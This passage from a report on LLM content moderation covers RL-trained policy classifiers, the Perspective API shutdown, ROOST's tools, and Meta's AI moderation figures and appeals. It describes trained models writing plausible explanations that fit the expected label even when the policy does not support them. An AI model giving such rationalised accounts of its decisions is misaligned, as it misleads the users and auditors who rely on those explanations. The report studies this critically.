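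Liu and colleagues mainly measured recall at the threshold where precision is 90%. Reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples (200 for one task and 661 for another) often matched or beat fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning to a model already fine-tuned on thousands of examples typically raised recall by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the gain was smaller for models fine-tuned on tens of thousands.

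Even a few hundred examples may be more than necessary. For one task, the team sampled six answers to each of 677 examples and found 61 on which the model's answers differed. Training on those 61 gave an F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full set. The formula helps explain why, since examples that always get the same answer contribute little. A platform can find the examples with differing answers before anyone labels them, so its experts might be able to label only a few dozen.

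The results depended heavily on the training settings. On the same task, recall at 90% precision rose from 0.18 to 0.85 when the team increased the batch size, the amount of data the model processes before each update, from 128 to 2,048. Another platform that used the same method with a small batch could get much worse results than the team's main results.

Rewarding only the right verdict also damaged the explanations, which shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Models that were fine-tuned first kept a tidy format, but they increasingly wrote plausible reasons for the expected label, even when the policy didn't support them. The team added rewards for adequate length and for reasoning that a second language model judged consistent with the policy. F1 on the first task rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for one model and from 0.47 to 0.60 for another, although the confidence intervals overlap.

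Liu and colleagues call their tasks only Task1, Task2 and Task3, so it is unclear whether any of this applies to hate speech or extremism. Their few concrete examples, comparing two profile images and checking for a web link, fit impersonation or scams better than hate speech. They write that such models can surpass average human performance, but they give no human scores for comparison.

They also didn't test whether a trained model follows an edited policy. A platform that used this method might have to retrain the model after each rule change, losing part of the advantage of putting the policy in the prompt, though it would still need far fewer new labels than before.

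### Smaller platforms after Perspective API

Most small platforms can't run a training programme like Meta's. Many relied on Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the API, announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service's last day will be December 31, 2026. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and it is not offering users direct help to migrate.

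A policy-as-prompt classifier can replace Perspective, but the site using it has to write a definition of toxicity and choose a new threshold. A news site that hid every comment Perspective scored above 0.8 for toxicity never had to write that definition.

ROOST runs a community for open safety models, which began with gpt-oss-safeguard and now includes CoPE-B. To help platforms without policy staff, it hosts "policy packs", ready-made policies that anyone can copy. One is the Christchurch Call Foundation's terrorism policy. ROOST warns that a pack may not work with every setup. The Foundation's policy, for example, has separate labels for exceptions and for unrelated content, so a platform would have to rewrite it for CoPE-B, which can only output 0 or 1.

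CoPE also works inside Coop, ROOST's content review tool. According to ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE*, a platform writes its policy in Zentropi's interface, and Coop sends each post's text to Zentropi and receives a score between 0 and 1. The platform can use the score in a rule, such as acting only on posts above 0.8. This integration uses the first CoPE model, which supports only US English and cuts off text after 8,000 tokens. ROOST advises platforms to audit the model's decisions because biases in the training data may affect some demographic groups.

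The scores ROOST quotes for CoPE come from Zentropi's own tests, not from a platform using it. Discord was an early tester of gpt-oss-safeguard, but OpenAI's announcement gives no results from Discord. ROOST acknowledges that its members lack reliable benchmarks for comparing models and that custom policies make the problem harder.

### Who controls the policy text

When a classifier reads the policy directly, anyone who can edit the text can change enforcement. Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, welcomes this because it puts policy writers in charge and frees engineers for other work. Willner, a co-founder of Zentropi, describes using its tools to build, in about an hour, a classifier that detects requests to undress real people. The classifier did well on examples from X, but Willner had not tried it on a second dataset.

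Palla and colleagues expect the jobs of engineer and policy writer to merge. An engineer with no policy training may change what a rule means by rewording a prompt to raise its accuracy, and a policy writer has to learn how models respond to wording. Palla and colleagues recommend regular joint sessions and shared documentation, and suggest that platforms may eventually employ "AI policy translators".

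They also worry that platforms will choose rules because a model can apply them easily. Rules that depend on context would gradually disappear, and different communities would end up with similar, simpler policies. CoPE's training already creates some pressure in this direction because it left out rules about an author's intentions.

An edit to a policy prompt can change individual decisions even when overall accuracy stays about the same, so checking accuracy alone is not enough to test it. Palla and colleagues used 2,115 playlist requests from a music platform and reported results for six labels, including hate. They gave GPT-4o mini the same policies in several styles. The model was most accurate with a version structured in sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. A version with altered punctuation and a more concise version were almost equally accurate, at 78.9%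 and 79.0%, but they led to different answers for some requests.

With scores like these, each version would make about 210 errors on 1,000 requests. If the two versions never made an error on the same request, they would disagree on about 420 of them. A platform could therefore replace one wording with the other, find no change in accuracy, and still change the outcome for many users. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a range of wordings, comparing results across demographic groups, and keeping a library of difficult cases such as satire and regional references.

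They also propose a "prompt genealogy", a record of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Even a change in punctuation can affect verdicts, but documenting every such edit would be tedious. A compromise would be to require a full entry only when an edit changes verdicts on a fixed set of test posts.

Explaining a decision to the user is harder. Suppose a platform removes a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. The policy may lack an exception for quotations, or the model may have ignored one. The policy's author, the engineer who wrote the prompt and the model's developer may all have contributed. The model's own explanation may not settle the matter, because Liu and colleagues found that explanations tend to be written to fit the label. Rerunning the post with a clearer exception would be more informative. If the decision changes consistently, the wording was probably at fault.

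### Meta's figures for its live system

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years, wherever the new systems consistently beat its existing methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools use large language models. Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026) cites Financial Times reporting that the tools had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. Meta didn't explain in its announcement whether the models read a written policy for each decision, so they may not all be policy-as-prompt classifiers.

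Meta's announcement names terrorism as an enforcement priority but reports results only for other problems, mainly scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation. On solicitation, the new systems found twice as many violations as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also states that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but it doesn't give accuracy figures for any language.

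Meta later said that, on average across violations, its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Accuracy can fall in one category even when the average improves. For example, if human reviewers made 900 mistakes on scams and 100 on hate speech, and the models made 700 and 170, total mistakes would fall by 13% while mistakes on hate speech rose by 70%.

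Another low figure comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which reports that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced in one quarter of 2025. Meta calls this "enforcement precision", but precision usually means the share of removals that were correct, and Meta's figure is a share of all content. If a company hosted 200 billion items and removed 1 billion of them, 150 million by mistake, its figure on Meta's measure would be 0.075%, even though 15% of its removals were wrong. The summary doesn't break the errors down by language or by the group affected.

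Meta also reported that the prevalence of most kinds of violation was steady in late 2025. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026), however, describes a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. The two findings may not conflict, because Meta counts violations of its own policy and the Center may count comments that the policy allows.

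Meta plans to use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. If the measuring model misses the same kinds of posts as the enforcement model, the prevalence figures will leave those posts out too.

### Appeals and outside scrutiny

Appeals should reveal some wrongful removals, but they are less informative when AI also decides them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake could often appeal only to AI. Meta had said in March that people would continue to play a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. A model that reviews its own decision using the same policy and text will probably repeat its mistake, so a low rate of successful appeals wouldn't prove that the original decisions were right.

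Dupré reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, especially outside English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. The employees are anonymous, their colleagues have lost jobs to the change, and their accounts don't include error rates. But the accounts cover languages for which Meta has published no accuracy figures.

In October 2026, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally, after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions on its accounts. Wallace reports that the court also required Meta to explain how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. Prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied and that errors varied by candidate. Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The measures it listed included human review within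 two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts.

That dispute wasn't about hate speech or terrorism rules, and it doesn't show that a language model misread a policy. In another case that month, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Meta first blamed unusually high activity and then its network security systems. Without access to the records, outsiders can't tell whether errors like these come from a policy, a classifier or some other part of the system.

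The Oversight Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, which is more access than most have had. In March, its co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, asked Meta to run regular audits and publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones. In October, the Board announced in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that it was preparing guidance for the whole industry, based partly on this access, and asked the public for evidence on appeals, audits and languages with little training data.

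Independent auditors would need a random sample of a platform's posts, including ones it left up, to check its error rates. They would also need the policy in force, the classifier's output for each post, and labels from people who speak the language. Publishing this data could expose users' private posts and help people evade the classifier. A platform could instead give auditors confidential access and let them publish the error rates for each policy, language and targeted group.
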